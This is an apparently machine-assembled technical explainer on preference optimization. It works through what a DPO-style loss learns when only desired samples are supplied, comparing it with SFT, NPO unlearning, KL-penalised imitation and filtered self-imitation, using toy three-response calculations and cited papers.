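# What preference optimization learns when no negative examples are supplied

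## Preference optimization, reference models and positive-unlabelled data

Preference optimization is a family of methods for adjusting a trained language model so that it produces more of the responses people want. The training data are usually pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on these pairs with a single loss function and needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), but developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple to run.

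Many datasets of good responses contain no comparisons. Deleting the term for the rejected response from the DPO formula gives a loss that can still be used on them. It is less clear what a model learns from this loss, because the rejected response serves a purpose in DPO that is only apparent from the derivation.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes a response y to a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) begins its account with this definition. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so training that makes one response more likely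 must make at least one other less likely, even if the training data doesn't specify which.

Real prompts have far too many possible responses to list. A toy case with one prompt and three responses keeps the sums short:

| Response | Reference model, π_ref | Desired samples, p+ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference optimization. A desired sample is a response that someone has marked as good, with no rejected response paired with it, and p+ is the distribution of such samples. Here A makes up half of the desired samples, although the reference model rarely produces it. C is the reference model's most common output but never appears among the desired samples. Nobody has marked C as bad, so it may be absent because people dislike it or because nobody collected it.

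The plainest way to use desired samples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of the given responses. It minimizes

−E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from p+.

This loss is 1.609 (with natural logarithms) for the untrained reference model. Its minimum is 0.693, reached only by a model that matches p+ exactly, giving A and B probability 0.5 each.

The gap between the two numbers, 0.916, is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

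KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them can change its value. KL(p+ ‖ π_ref) is 0.916, but KL(π_ref ‖ p+) is infinite because C has probability 0.5 under the reference model and zero under p+. The SFT loss equals a constant plus KL(p+ ‖ π), so SFT minimizes the divergence with the data distribution first, which Lambert and others call the forward direction. Forward KL penalizes a model for leaving out something the data contain. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), penalizes it for producing things that have little or no probability under the target, and penalizes omissions only lightly.

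### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO starts from a different objective. Suppose that a reward r(x,y) scores every response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method DPO set out to simplify, looks for the model that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The first term favours high-scoring responses. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, and β controls the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward is accurate only near the responses people have judged, and because the model can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The reference model normally comes from an earlier round of SFT.

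This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one expectation gives −β E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]. The quantity π_ref exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, since it need not sum to one, so divide it by its sum over all responses:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The objective then becomes −β KL(π ‖ π_ref exp(r/β)/Z) + β log Z(x). The second part does not depend on π. The first part is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the two distributions coincide. Hence the best model is

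π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

or, leaving out the constant, π ∝ π_ref exp(r/β).

In the toy case, suppose the reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. With β = 1, Z is 1.859 and the best model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.146, 0.585 and 0.269. Lowering β to 0.5 changes these to 0.176, 0.705 and 0.119, and as β approaches zero they approach 0.2, 0.8 and 0. B stays four times as likely as A throughout, as it was in the reference model, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. SFT on the desired samples would also favour A and B over C, but it would make A and B equally likely.

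For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the solution hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is how much more likely training has made a response, on a log scale. Multiplying it by β gives the implicit reward. For the model with β = 1 above, the implicit rewards are 0.380, 0.380 and −0.620. Each is too low by log Z = 0.620, and adding that back recovers the rewards 1, 1 and 0. The trained and reference models together therefore determine the reward up to a constant, which can differ for every prompt.

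Next comes a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability of preferring response y_w to response y_l depend on the difference in their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Put the expression for the reward into this formula and β log Z(x) appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels. In the toy case the probability of preferring A to C is σ(0.380 + 0.620) = σ(1) = 0.731, the same as one gets from the true rewards. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a data set of comparisons, gives the DPO loss:

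−E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

The β log Z(x) terms cancel only when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, because both rewards then contain the same Z(x). Comparing responses to two different prompts would leave β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). Within a prompt, the missing constant affects neither the predicted comparisons nor the best model, just as adding 5 to every reward in the toy case changes neither. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt.

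Each DPO update has one term that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and another that lowers that of the rejected one. Both terms have the same weight, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the correct ranking's margin grows. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can improve even when both responses become less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. Lambert points out that this often happens in training.

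### Deleting the rejected response

Take away the rejected response and its term, and what remains is the desired-only loss:

−E[log σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))], with y drawn from p+.

Without a rejected response, the loss still has a reference model and a β, and like the full DPO loss it starts at log 2 = 0.693, because every log-ratio is zero when training begins. But with no second reward to subtract, β log Z(x) no longer cancels. In the earlier calculation, A had an implicit reward of 0.380 and a reward of 1. Applying σ gives 0.594 for the implicit reward and 0.731 for the reward. Adding 5 to every reward, which did not change the comparisons, would raise the 0.731 to 0.998 and leave the 0.594 unchanged. The derivation therefore does not justify reading σ(β log(π/π_ref)) as the probability that somebody prefers A to a stated alternative. The formula comes from a preference model, but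 whether minimizing the loss still teaches a preference, or amounts to imitation held near the reference model, has to be worked out separately. One reason to doubt that it teaches a preference is that C has probability zero at the loss's minimum, although nobody rejected it.

DPO can also be trained on only the rejected half of each pair. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this to make models forget particular training texts, such as private or copyrighted ones. They treated each text as a rejected response with no preferred partner, dropped the preferred term from DPO and kept −log σ(−β log(π/π_ref)), up to a constant factor. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies for models to unlearn, their method was the first to get reasonable results when forgetting half of the data or more. It has become a widely used baseline for unlearning, according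 to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025). Rejected responses can therefore provide a useful training signal without preferred partners, but Zhang and colleagues got their best TOFU results by also using positive examples, through an ordinary SFT-style loss on texts the model should retain.

The oldest source of desired-only data is demonstrations, which are responses that someone wrote or chose as examples to follow. They have no rejected counterparts because nobody wrote any. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully published training recipe, used about a million, mainly generated by stronger language models.

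Approved outputs are different because the model has also produced many responses that received no approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learns from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can leave on a chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages get one. A missing heart doesn't mean that a user disliked the message, and most of the other 99.9% were presumably fine. The reward model was nevertheless trained on every message without a heart as a zero, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which users rarely react to warmly.

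A third source of positive-only data is filtering. In rejection sampling, developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 responses to a prompt from the current model, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a set of about 800,000 fine-tuning samples for its R1 model partly in this way. Filtering discards bad responses that the ranking has already identified, so training on the filtered samples alone is harder to justify than it would be if no negatives had been available.

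### Positives and an unlabelled mixture

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is learning from labelled examples of one class and a set of unlabelled examples. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) uses browser bookmarks as an example. Someone bookmarks a few web pages she likes, and software tries to learn her taste. Every bookmarked page is a positive. The other pages include some she would dislike and some she would like but never saved, so treating them all as dislikes would teach the software to reject pages very similar to her favourites. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) write the distribution of unlabelled data as α times the distribution of positives plus (1 − α) times the distribution of negatives, where α, the class prior, is the share of positives in the unlabelled data.

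In preference optimization the desired samples are the positives, and the reference model's own outputs are the unlabelled mixture. A usable reference model already gives some acceptable responses and some unacceptable ones, with no label on any of them. In symbols,

π_ref = α p+ + (1 − α) p−,

where p− is the distribution of undesired responses, from which nobody has supplied a sample, and α is how often the reference model's output is already acceptable, a figure that neither the desired samples nor the outputs carry on their face.

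Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same assignment in practice in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*. They treat a strong model's single answer to each prompt as the positive and several answers from the small model they are training as unlabelled, because some of those may be correct in a different way. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, apply the idea to single findings within a response. They treat a finding as positive if the radiologist's report mentions it and as unlabelled if it doesn't, since an omitted finding may still be present. When radiologists annotated a set of X-rays again, they found an enlarged heart in 32, and the original reports had failed to mention it in 14 of those.

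Bekker and Davis distinguish two ways the data can arrive. Heart reactions fit the single-training-set scenario, in which some of the good messages in a single stream get a label. Demonstrations fit the case-control scenario, in which positives and unlabelled material are drawn separately. The toy case is also case-control, with desired samples drawn from p+ and outputs drawn from π_ref.

The desired-only loss does not use both sets, however. For the three responses it comes to

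−0.5 log σ(β log(π(A)/0.1)) − 0.5 log σ(β log(π(B)/0.4)).

The reference model enters only through the probabilities it gives to A and B. Its most common output, C, contributes no term.

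## What the loss does when only desired samples enter it

The gradient of a loss determines what each training update does to the model. For one desired sample, the chain rule gives the gradient of the desired-only loss as

−β σ(−β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) ∇log π(y|x).

The SFT gradient on the same sample is −∇log π(y|x). The preference loss's gradient is the same vector scaled by the constant β and a weight, σ(−β log(π/π_ref)). The reference model affects an update only through that weight.

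### A weight that shrinks as the sample gets likelier

This loss differs from SFT in its weight, since a different learning rate can offset the constant β. When training begins, the log-ratio is zero and every sample has a weight of 1/2. The weight then falls as the sample becomes more likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), making each token about 10% more likely. The log-ratio is then 20, the implicit reward is 2, and the weight is σ(−2) = 0.119, less than a quarter of its initial value.

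DPO's gradient weight depends on the margin between two responses. With no rejected response, the weight depends only on the desired sample, and it falls once the model has moved far enough from the reference on that sample.

The weight never reaches zero, so learning slows but doesn't stop. As a rough calculation, suppose SFT gains one nat on a sample per update, and the desired-only loss gains an amount equal to its weight. With β = 0.1, the desired-only loss needs about 84 updates to gain 20 nats, compared with 20 for SFT, and about 576 to gain 40 nats, compared with 40 for SFT. The effect resembles early stopping, which ends training before a model fits its data too closely, except that it acts on each sample separately. Samples the model learns quickly lose most of their weight, while those it learns slowly keep a weight near 1/2.

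The weight falls sooner for long responses because the log-ratio adds up over tokens. A 1,000-token response reaches a weight of 0.119 after gaining only 0.02 nats per token. A 20-token response has to gain a full nat per token, which makes each token 2.7 times likelier. A data set of mixed lengths therefore trains the model more strongly per token on short responses.

The weight measures improvement over the reference model, which can differ greatly from the probability the model now gives the sample. If the reference model already gives a short answer a probability of 0.9, the probability ratio can't rise above 1.11, so with β = 0.1 the weight never drops below 0.497. With the same β, a long response whose probability has risen from e^−300 under the reference model to e^−250 has a weight of 0.007, although the model would still almost never generate it.

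Other variants of SFT weight samples by the model's current probability. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for smaller updates on samples whose probability is approaching one, because further training on them adds noise and slows learning on the rest. That rule would shrink the weight of the 0.9 answer and keep training on the long response. DFT, a 2025 variant of SFT, does the opposite and gives larger weights to samples that are already likely under the model, as *InfoSFT* (2026) explains. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DFT's weighting to each token when training a 744-billion-parameter model, with an explicit KL penalty to prevent drift. Since published methods disagree on the direction of the weighting, a weight that falls as training succeeds needs more justification than its derivation from the DPO formula.

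### The distribution at the minimum

Suppose now that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training runs until the loss stops falling. Finding the minimum is then a calculus problem with one constraint, that the probabilities sum to one. For a given prompt, the derivative of the loss with respect to π(y) is

−β (p+(y)/π(y)) / (1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β).

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one desired response to another cannot lower the loss. The derivative must therefore be equal for all responses that occur in p+, which means that

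(p+/π) / (1 + (π/π_ref)^β) is constant wherever p+ is above zero.

The derivative of the loss is zero with respect to the probability of any response outside the support of p+. Moving that probability to any desired response would lower the loss, so π = 0 for every response outside the support at the minimum. The loss is strictly convex in the probabilities of the desired responses, so the minimum is unique.

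In the toy case with β = 1, the condition is π(A)(1 + 10π(A)) = π(B)(1 + 2.5π(B)). Substituting π(B) = 1 − π(A) gives 7.5π(A)² + 7π(A) − 3.5 = 0, whose positive root is 0.361. The best model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.361, 0.639 and 0. Its loss is 0.365, compared with 0.385 at the SFT solution and 0.693 for the untrained model.

Solving the same equation for other values of β gives the following.

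| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 (same as SFT) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.639 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0 |
| approaching infinity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

As β approaches zero, (π/π_ref)^β approaches 1 for every response. The denominator becomes a constant 2, and π = p+. At the other extreme, where π is so far above π_ref that (π/π_ref)^β dwarfs the 1 beside it, the condition rearranges to

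π ∝ p+^(1/(1+β)) π_ref^(β/(1+β)), roughly.

This is a weighted geometric average of the data and the reference model. The reference's weight is β/(1+β), which is 1/11 at β = 0.1 and 1/2 at β = 1. For the toy case at β = 1, the approximation gives 0.333 and 0.667. The exact answer is somewhat closer to the data because B's probability has risen only 1.6-fold, too little for the approximation to be good.

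C gets zero probability in every row because the loss has no term for it. The reference model only shifts probability among the desired responses, towards those to which it already gave higher probability. Under DPO's original objective, C kept a probability of 0.269 at β = 1, and a larger β would have brought it closer to its original 0.5. Under the desired-only loss, even an infinite β leaves C at zero. A developer who raises β to preserve the model's other behaviour will slow the training down, but responses missing from the desired samples will still have zero probability at the loss's minimum.

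Demonstration data often contain just one response per prompt. For such a prompt, the loss on the data is lowest when the model gives that response probability one, whatever the values of β and π_ref, and the same is true of SFT. The reweighting in the table only matters when a prompt has several different desired responses. With one response per prompt, the reference model affects how training proceeds, through the shrinking weight, and the result depends on when training stops.

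### Where the downward pressure comes from

An ordinary classifier trained only on desired samples would learn nothing useful, because it could drive its loss towards zero by labelling every input good. The desired-only loss looks like the loss of such a classifier, with σ(β log(π/π_ref)) as its output. This output is above 1/2 for any response that is more likely under the trained model than under the reference model.

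The model cannot score every response above 1/2, because the average of π/π_ref over the reference model's outputs is Σ π_ref × (π/π_ref) = Σ π = 1. If the ratio is above 1 for some responses, it must be below 1 for others. Nothing in the loss pushes any response down except this requirement that probabilities sum to one.

Suppose each of the three toy responses has its own adjustable score, and the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The first update on a sample of A changes the scores of A, B and C in the proportions 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5. B loses almost as much as C, even though B is also a desired response. An update on B changes the scores in the proportions −0.1, 0.6 and −0.5. Averaged over the data, A gains 0.4, B gains 0.1 and C loses 0.5. B's score rises only because the data includes samples of B, and an equally good response with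 no samples would have lost score as C did.

*ProFit* (2026) makes this complaint about SFT at the level of single tokens, because raising the probability of the token in the given response suppresses all the alternatives, including valid paraphrases. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) offers a way to compare losses in this respect by working out the next-token distribution that each gradient pulls the model towards. For SFT, this distribution puts all its probability on the observed token. For the desired-only loss, it is the model's current distribution with a small share moved to the observed token. The share is β times the weight, so with β = 0.1 it starts at 5% and falls to 1.2% by the end of the 200-token example. Each update is therefore gentler than in SFT, but it still lowers the probability of every other token, including valid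 alternatives.

For real responses, normalization also requires very little probability to move. If the tokens of a 200-token response have an average log-probability of −1, the whole response has a probability of e^−200. The training described above raises this to e^−180, so all the other responses together lose less than e^−180. Normalization has a noticeable effect only at positions along the desired response. At a typical position, the probability of the desired next token rises from 0.368 to 0.407, and the alternatives lose 0.039 between them. This calculation doesn't determine what happens after a different opening sentence or in reply to a different prompt.

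What happens there depends on how the network generalizes, because its responses share parameters instead of having separate scores. Suppose A and C are both long, and training can therefore only multiply their probabilities by a common factor. With β = 1, the minimum moves to 0.09 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.44 for C. C keeps most of its probability, and A becomes slightly rarer than before training, even though it makes up half of the desired samples. If the network ties C to B instead, the minimum is 0.30 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.39 for C. With no ties, C disappears. The desired samples, the loss and the reference model are identical in all three cases, so the differences in C's probability come from the network and not from any judgement about C in the data.

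The full DPO loss also only partly determines where probability moves. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the probability they lose moves to responses outside the data set, and confirms this in an experiment. Removing the rejected response from the loss rules out this case, because the desired-only loss cannot improve while all the desired samples become less likely. But it doesn't otherwise specify which responses should lose probability.

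### The mirror image: learning only from rejected responses

The closest published counterpart to the desired-only loss is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that Zhang and colleagues obtained by deleting the preferred response. Its weight is proportional to σ(β log(π/π_ref)), which shrinks as the unwanted text becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent on the SFT loss, which makes the given texts less likely. By the same algebra, the desired-only loss becomes SFT in the same limit, up to a constant scale.

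Of these two limits, SFT is safer than gradient ascent because its loss has a floor, 0.693 in the toy case, whereas a log-probability can fall without limit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent soon reduced the model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They also proved that in a simplified case, logistic regression with nearly unrelated inputs, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The shrinking weight thus stabilizes a method that would otherwise fail. SFT on desired samples is already stable, and the weight slows it down, so NPO's success is weak evidence that adding the weight to SFT would help much.

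The TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, shows the practical difference. A method passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish its model from one never trained on the deleted authors. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, gradient ascent did best at its sixth update and then deteriorated sharply, while NPO levelled off. The best stopping point for gradient ascent also varied from case to case. When they removed 10%, only NPO combined with an SFT loss on the texts to be retained passed while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Raising the weight of that SFT loss from 0 to 2 surprised the researchers by improving forgetting as well as general performance. They suspect that the retained texts preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. A weight of 5 made forgetting worse again.

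The desired-only loss has a single best distribution for the prompt, while a negatives-only loss can have many, which helps explain why the positive texts matter. If C is the only rejected response in the toy case, the negatives-only loss reaches its minimum whenever π(C) = 0, however A and B divide the remaining probability. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for A and B give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1.

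With a separate score for each response, the first NPO update on C raises B's score four times as much as A's, because B is initially four times as likely. An earlier analysis by Ren and Sutherland found that single updates follow this pattern, with the suppressed text's probability going mostly to whatever the model already favours. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examined whether the direction persists over a whole training run. It recorded the final model's answers to held-out prompts, then measured whether the loss gradient at earlier checkpoints pointed towards those answers. For NPO on TOFU, with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, it did so at every checkpoint measured. Not every training run gives this result, even though its updates produce the final model. The same measurement on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm,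 was slightly below zero. NPO therefore seems to move towards a stable endpoint, determined by what the model already favoured.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) criticizes NPO's reliance on the reference model because it gives every text the same starting weight, whether the model has memorized it thoroughly or hardly at all. NPO then pushes weakly memorized texts further below their starting probability, even though they were nearly forgotten already, and does worse on strongly memorized ones. The desired-only loss has the same problem, since A and B both start at 1/2 although the reference model writes B four times as often.

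Fan and colleagues' remedy, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the length of the text. It outperformed NPO at forgetting on TOFU. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original model and lose much of their general ability, even when training includes a loss on retained texts. Both findings are plausible together, since π_ref is a poor baseline for measuring forgetting but also limits how far the model drifts.

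SimNPO also did better than NPO as an addition to DPO. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, penalized the reference model's own most likely response whenever the model being trained still ranked a pair wrongly. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatically judged benchmark of chat answers, was 46.4% with the SimNPO penalty, 43.9% with an NPO penalty, and 41.8% with DPO alone. Unlike unlearning, this set-up still had preferred responses in the data, which showed where the probability taken from penalized responses should go.

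### Desired samples as one half of a pointwise loss

Pointwise versions of DPO also do without pairs, but they normally have labels of both kinds. Each response stands alone with a mark such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) gives the loss of one such method, BCO, as a sum of two parts. For responses with a thumbs-up it is

−log σ(β log(π/π_ref) − δ),

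and for those with a thumbs-down it is −log σ(−(β log(π/π_ref) − δ)), where δ is a reference point for the implicit reward. With δ at zero, the thumbs-up part is exactly the desired-only loss.

The loss needs both parts for much the same reason that a classifier needs two classes. If C had a thumbs-down in the toy case, it would have its own term, and a network that tied C to A would have to trade off C's term against A's. Without the thumbs-down data, the loss doesn't include that trade-off. Setting δ to another fixed number does not replace the missing data. With δ = 2, for instance, the weight on a desired sample starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5, so the sample keeps influencing the model for longer, but the best distribution still gives C a probability of zero.

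## How this compares with imitation under a KL penalty

The desired-only loss includes the reference model but does not penalize the trained model for moving probability away from the reference model's other responses. A developer who wants to keep a model near its starting point can add a penalty equal to a KL divergence multiplied by a weight λ. The result depends on the direction of the divergence.

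### Closed forms for the explicit penalties

Take the SFT loss plus λ KL(π_ref ‖ π). The penalty equals a constant minus λ Σ π_ref log π, so up to a constant the objective is

−Σ (p+(y) + λ π_ref(y)) log π(y).

This is the SFT loss for a data set with λ samples from the reference model for every desired sample. Since SFT at its minimum copies the data distribution, the best model is the mixture

π = (p+ + λ π_ref)/(1 + λ).

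In the toy case, A, B and C get probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 when λ = 1. A developer could get the same result by adding the reference model's outputs to the fine-tuning data, without computing any divergence.

Now reverse both divergences and minimize KL(π ‖ p+) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref). Collecting the logarithms gives Σ π [(1 + λ) log π − log p+ − λ log π_ref], which is smallest at the geometric average

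π ∝ p+^(1/(1+λ)) π_ref^(λ/(1+λ)).

This is the earlier approximation to the desired-only loss's solution, with λ in place of β. At λ = 1 it gives 0.333, 0.667 and 0. C gets probability 0 because KL(π ‖ p+) is infinite for any model that can produce C.

A hybrid objective adds to the SFT loss the term λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the penalty in DPO's original objective. Its solution has no equally simple formula but is easy to find numerically.

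| Objective, with β or λ = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Desired-only loss | 0.361 | 0.639 | 0 |
| KL(π ‖ p+) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| SFT + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| SFT + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.277 | 0.497 | 0.227 |

The desired-only loss is closely related to the geometric average. In the toy case, it has the same solution at β = 1 as the geometric average has at λ = 0.70.

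The mixture keeps every response at no less than λ/(1 + λ) of its original probability, a lower bound that the desired-only loss lacks. At λ = 1, the bound is half the original probability. A single demonstration then gets at least half of the total probability, and the rest stays spread out as it was in the reference model.

The floor also makes the outcome depend less on how the network generalizes. In the earlier example of a network that ties C to A or to B, C's final probability under the desired-only loss ranged from 0 (without ties) to 0.44. Under the mixture objective with λ = 1, it ranges only from 0.25 to 0.46.

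During training, an explicit penalty pulls the model back harder as it moves away from the reference model, until the penalty balances the pull of the data. The desired-only loss pushes more weakly on a desired sample over time but never pulls back, so a developer who wants the model to stay close has to stop training. Stopping early may work about as well as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues on reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. At the same KL distance, an explicit penalty reached a higher learned reward than early stopping, but not a higher true reward. Those experiments did not involve SFT, so they are only indirect evidence here.

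### Imitating the reference model's successes

These formulas don't depend on where the desired samples came from, but their interpretation does. Suppose the reference model wrote the samples and a reviewer accepted them. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) derives a training method called PMPO from this setup. The derivation starts from the goal of finding a model π that maximizes log E[P(desired|y)], where y is drawn from π and P(desired|y) is the probability that a reviewer would accept response y.

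The derivation uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between two easier problems. For any auxiliary distribution q over responses,

log E[P(desired|y)] = Σ q log(π P(desired|y)/q) + KL(q ‖ π(y|desired)),

where π(y|desired) is the distribution of the model's accepted outputs. The expectation step holds π at π_ref and picks the q that makes the KL term zero. By Bayes' rule, this is

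q(y) = π_ref(y) P(desired|y)/Z, where Z is the share of the reference model's outputs that the reviewer accepts.

The maximization step then holds q fixed and improves π. In the first term, only Σ q log π depends on π, and this is the SFT objective on samples from q. The accepted outputs are already samples from q, so sampling from q doesn't require computing it. The whole procedure amounts to rejection sampling followed by SFT.

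The toy numbers are consistent with this account if the reviewer accepts A every time, B a quarter of the time and C never. Accepted samples of A and B then each make up 0.1 of the reference model's output, which gives p+ = (0.5, 0.5, 0). SFT on these accepted samples raises the acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.625.

Substituting q for p+ in the reverse divergence shows why this counts as preference learning:

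KL(π ‖ p+) = −E[log P(desired|y)] + KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log Z, with y drawn from π.

Apart from the constant log Z and the sign, this is DPO's original objective with the reward log P(desired|y) and β = 1. The distribution of accepted outputs, p+, is therefore the optimal policy for that reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes such optima as Bayesian posteriors, with the reference model as the prior. Here the evidence is that a reviewer accepted the response. Halving every acceptance rate would subtract log 2 from every reward and leave p+ unchanged. SFT minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(p+ ‖ π), but p+ minimizes both divergences if the model can represent it exactly.

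Abdolmaleki and colleagues' derivation needs no KL term when training uses only accepted samples, because the reference model generated those samples and so has already shaped the data. The weight of a KL term also made little difference in their experiments in that case. Adding a penalty counts the reference model twice. The mixture at λ = 1 restores C to 0.25, although the reviewer rejected it every time, and has an acceptance rate of 0.413. The geometric average is the optimal policy for the same reward with β raised from 1 to 1 + λ, and its acceptance rate at λ = 1 is 0.5. The desired-only loss at β = 1 reaches 0.521. Plain SFT on filtered outputs therefore follows the reviewer's preferences more closely than the loss derived from DPO does.

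Rejected samples do need the KL term. Since P(desired|y) is one minus the probability of rejection, Abdolmaleki and colleagues can rewrite the same SFT objective as the sum of a term that lowers the probability of rejected samples and −KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the toy case, the KL term contributes weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 on the log-probabilities of A, B and C. The rejections subtract 0, 0.3 and 0.5, leaving 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the same weights the accepted samples give directly.

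### How far filtered imitation improves a model

One round of filtering generally stops well short of the best policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that picks each action equally often has a 50% success rate. One round of imitating its own successes raises that rate to 50.005%, only 1% of the way to the optimum.

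Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, and that at every decision the relative gain equals the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, a measure of how far the policy has moved. In the toy case, the relative gain is (0.625 − 0.2)/0.2 = 2.125, and the χ² divergence is 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.4 − 1 = 2.125. Because a useless round hardly changes the policy, a developer can detect one without collecting new labels.

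Each repetition of the procedure reweights the model by P(desired|y) again. After k rounds the model is proportional to π_ref P(desired|y)^k, which is the optimal policy for the same reward with β = 1/k. In the toy case, the acceptance rate rises from 0.625 to 0.85 and then 0.956, while A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.941. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeating the procedure converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. Repetition cannot add a response that the reference model never produces. It also shrinks B's share toward zero, even though the reviewer accepts B a quarter of the time.

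Several other papers connect filtered imitation to reinforcement learning through gradients. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the current model is gradient ascent on the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, maximizes the probability itself when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On the log scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% on a hard question counts as much as one from 40% to 80% on an easier question. Davis and Recht find no reason to prefer the logarithm, and a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same maximum either way. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) also shows that fine-tuning on a model's own valid solutions is equivalent to REINFORCE. It finds that solutions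 from another source add terms with importance weights, which correct for sampling from a different distribution.

Accepted samples go out of date as the model moves away from the one that wrote them. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT in this situation as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. One way to get such a bound is to write the acceptance rate as an average over the reference model's outputs,

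E[(π/π_ref) P(desired|y)], with y drawn from π_ref,

and replace the ratio π/π_ref with 1 + log(π/π_ref), which is never larger. At the SFT solution in the toy case the bound is 0.383, while the true rate is 0.625.

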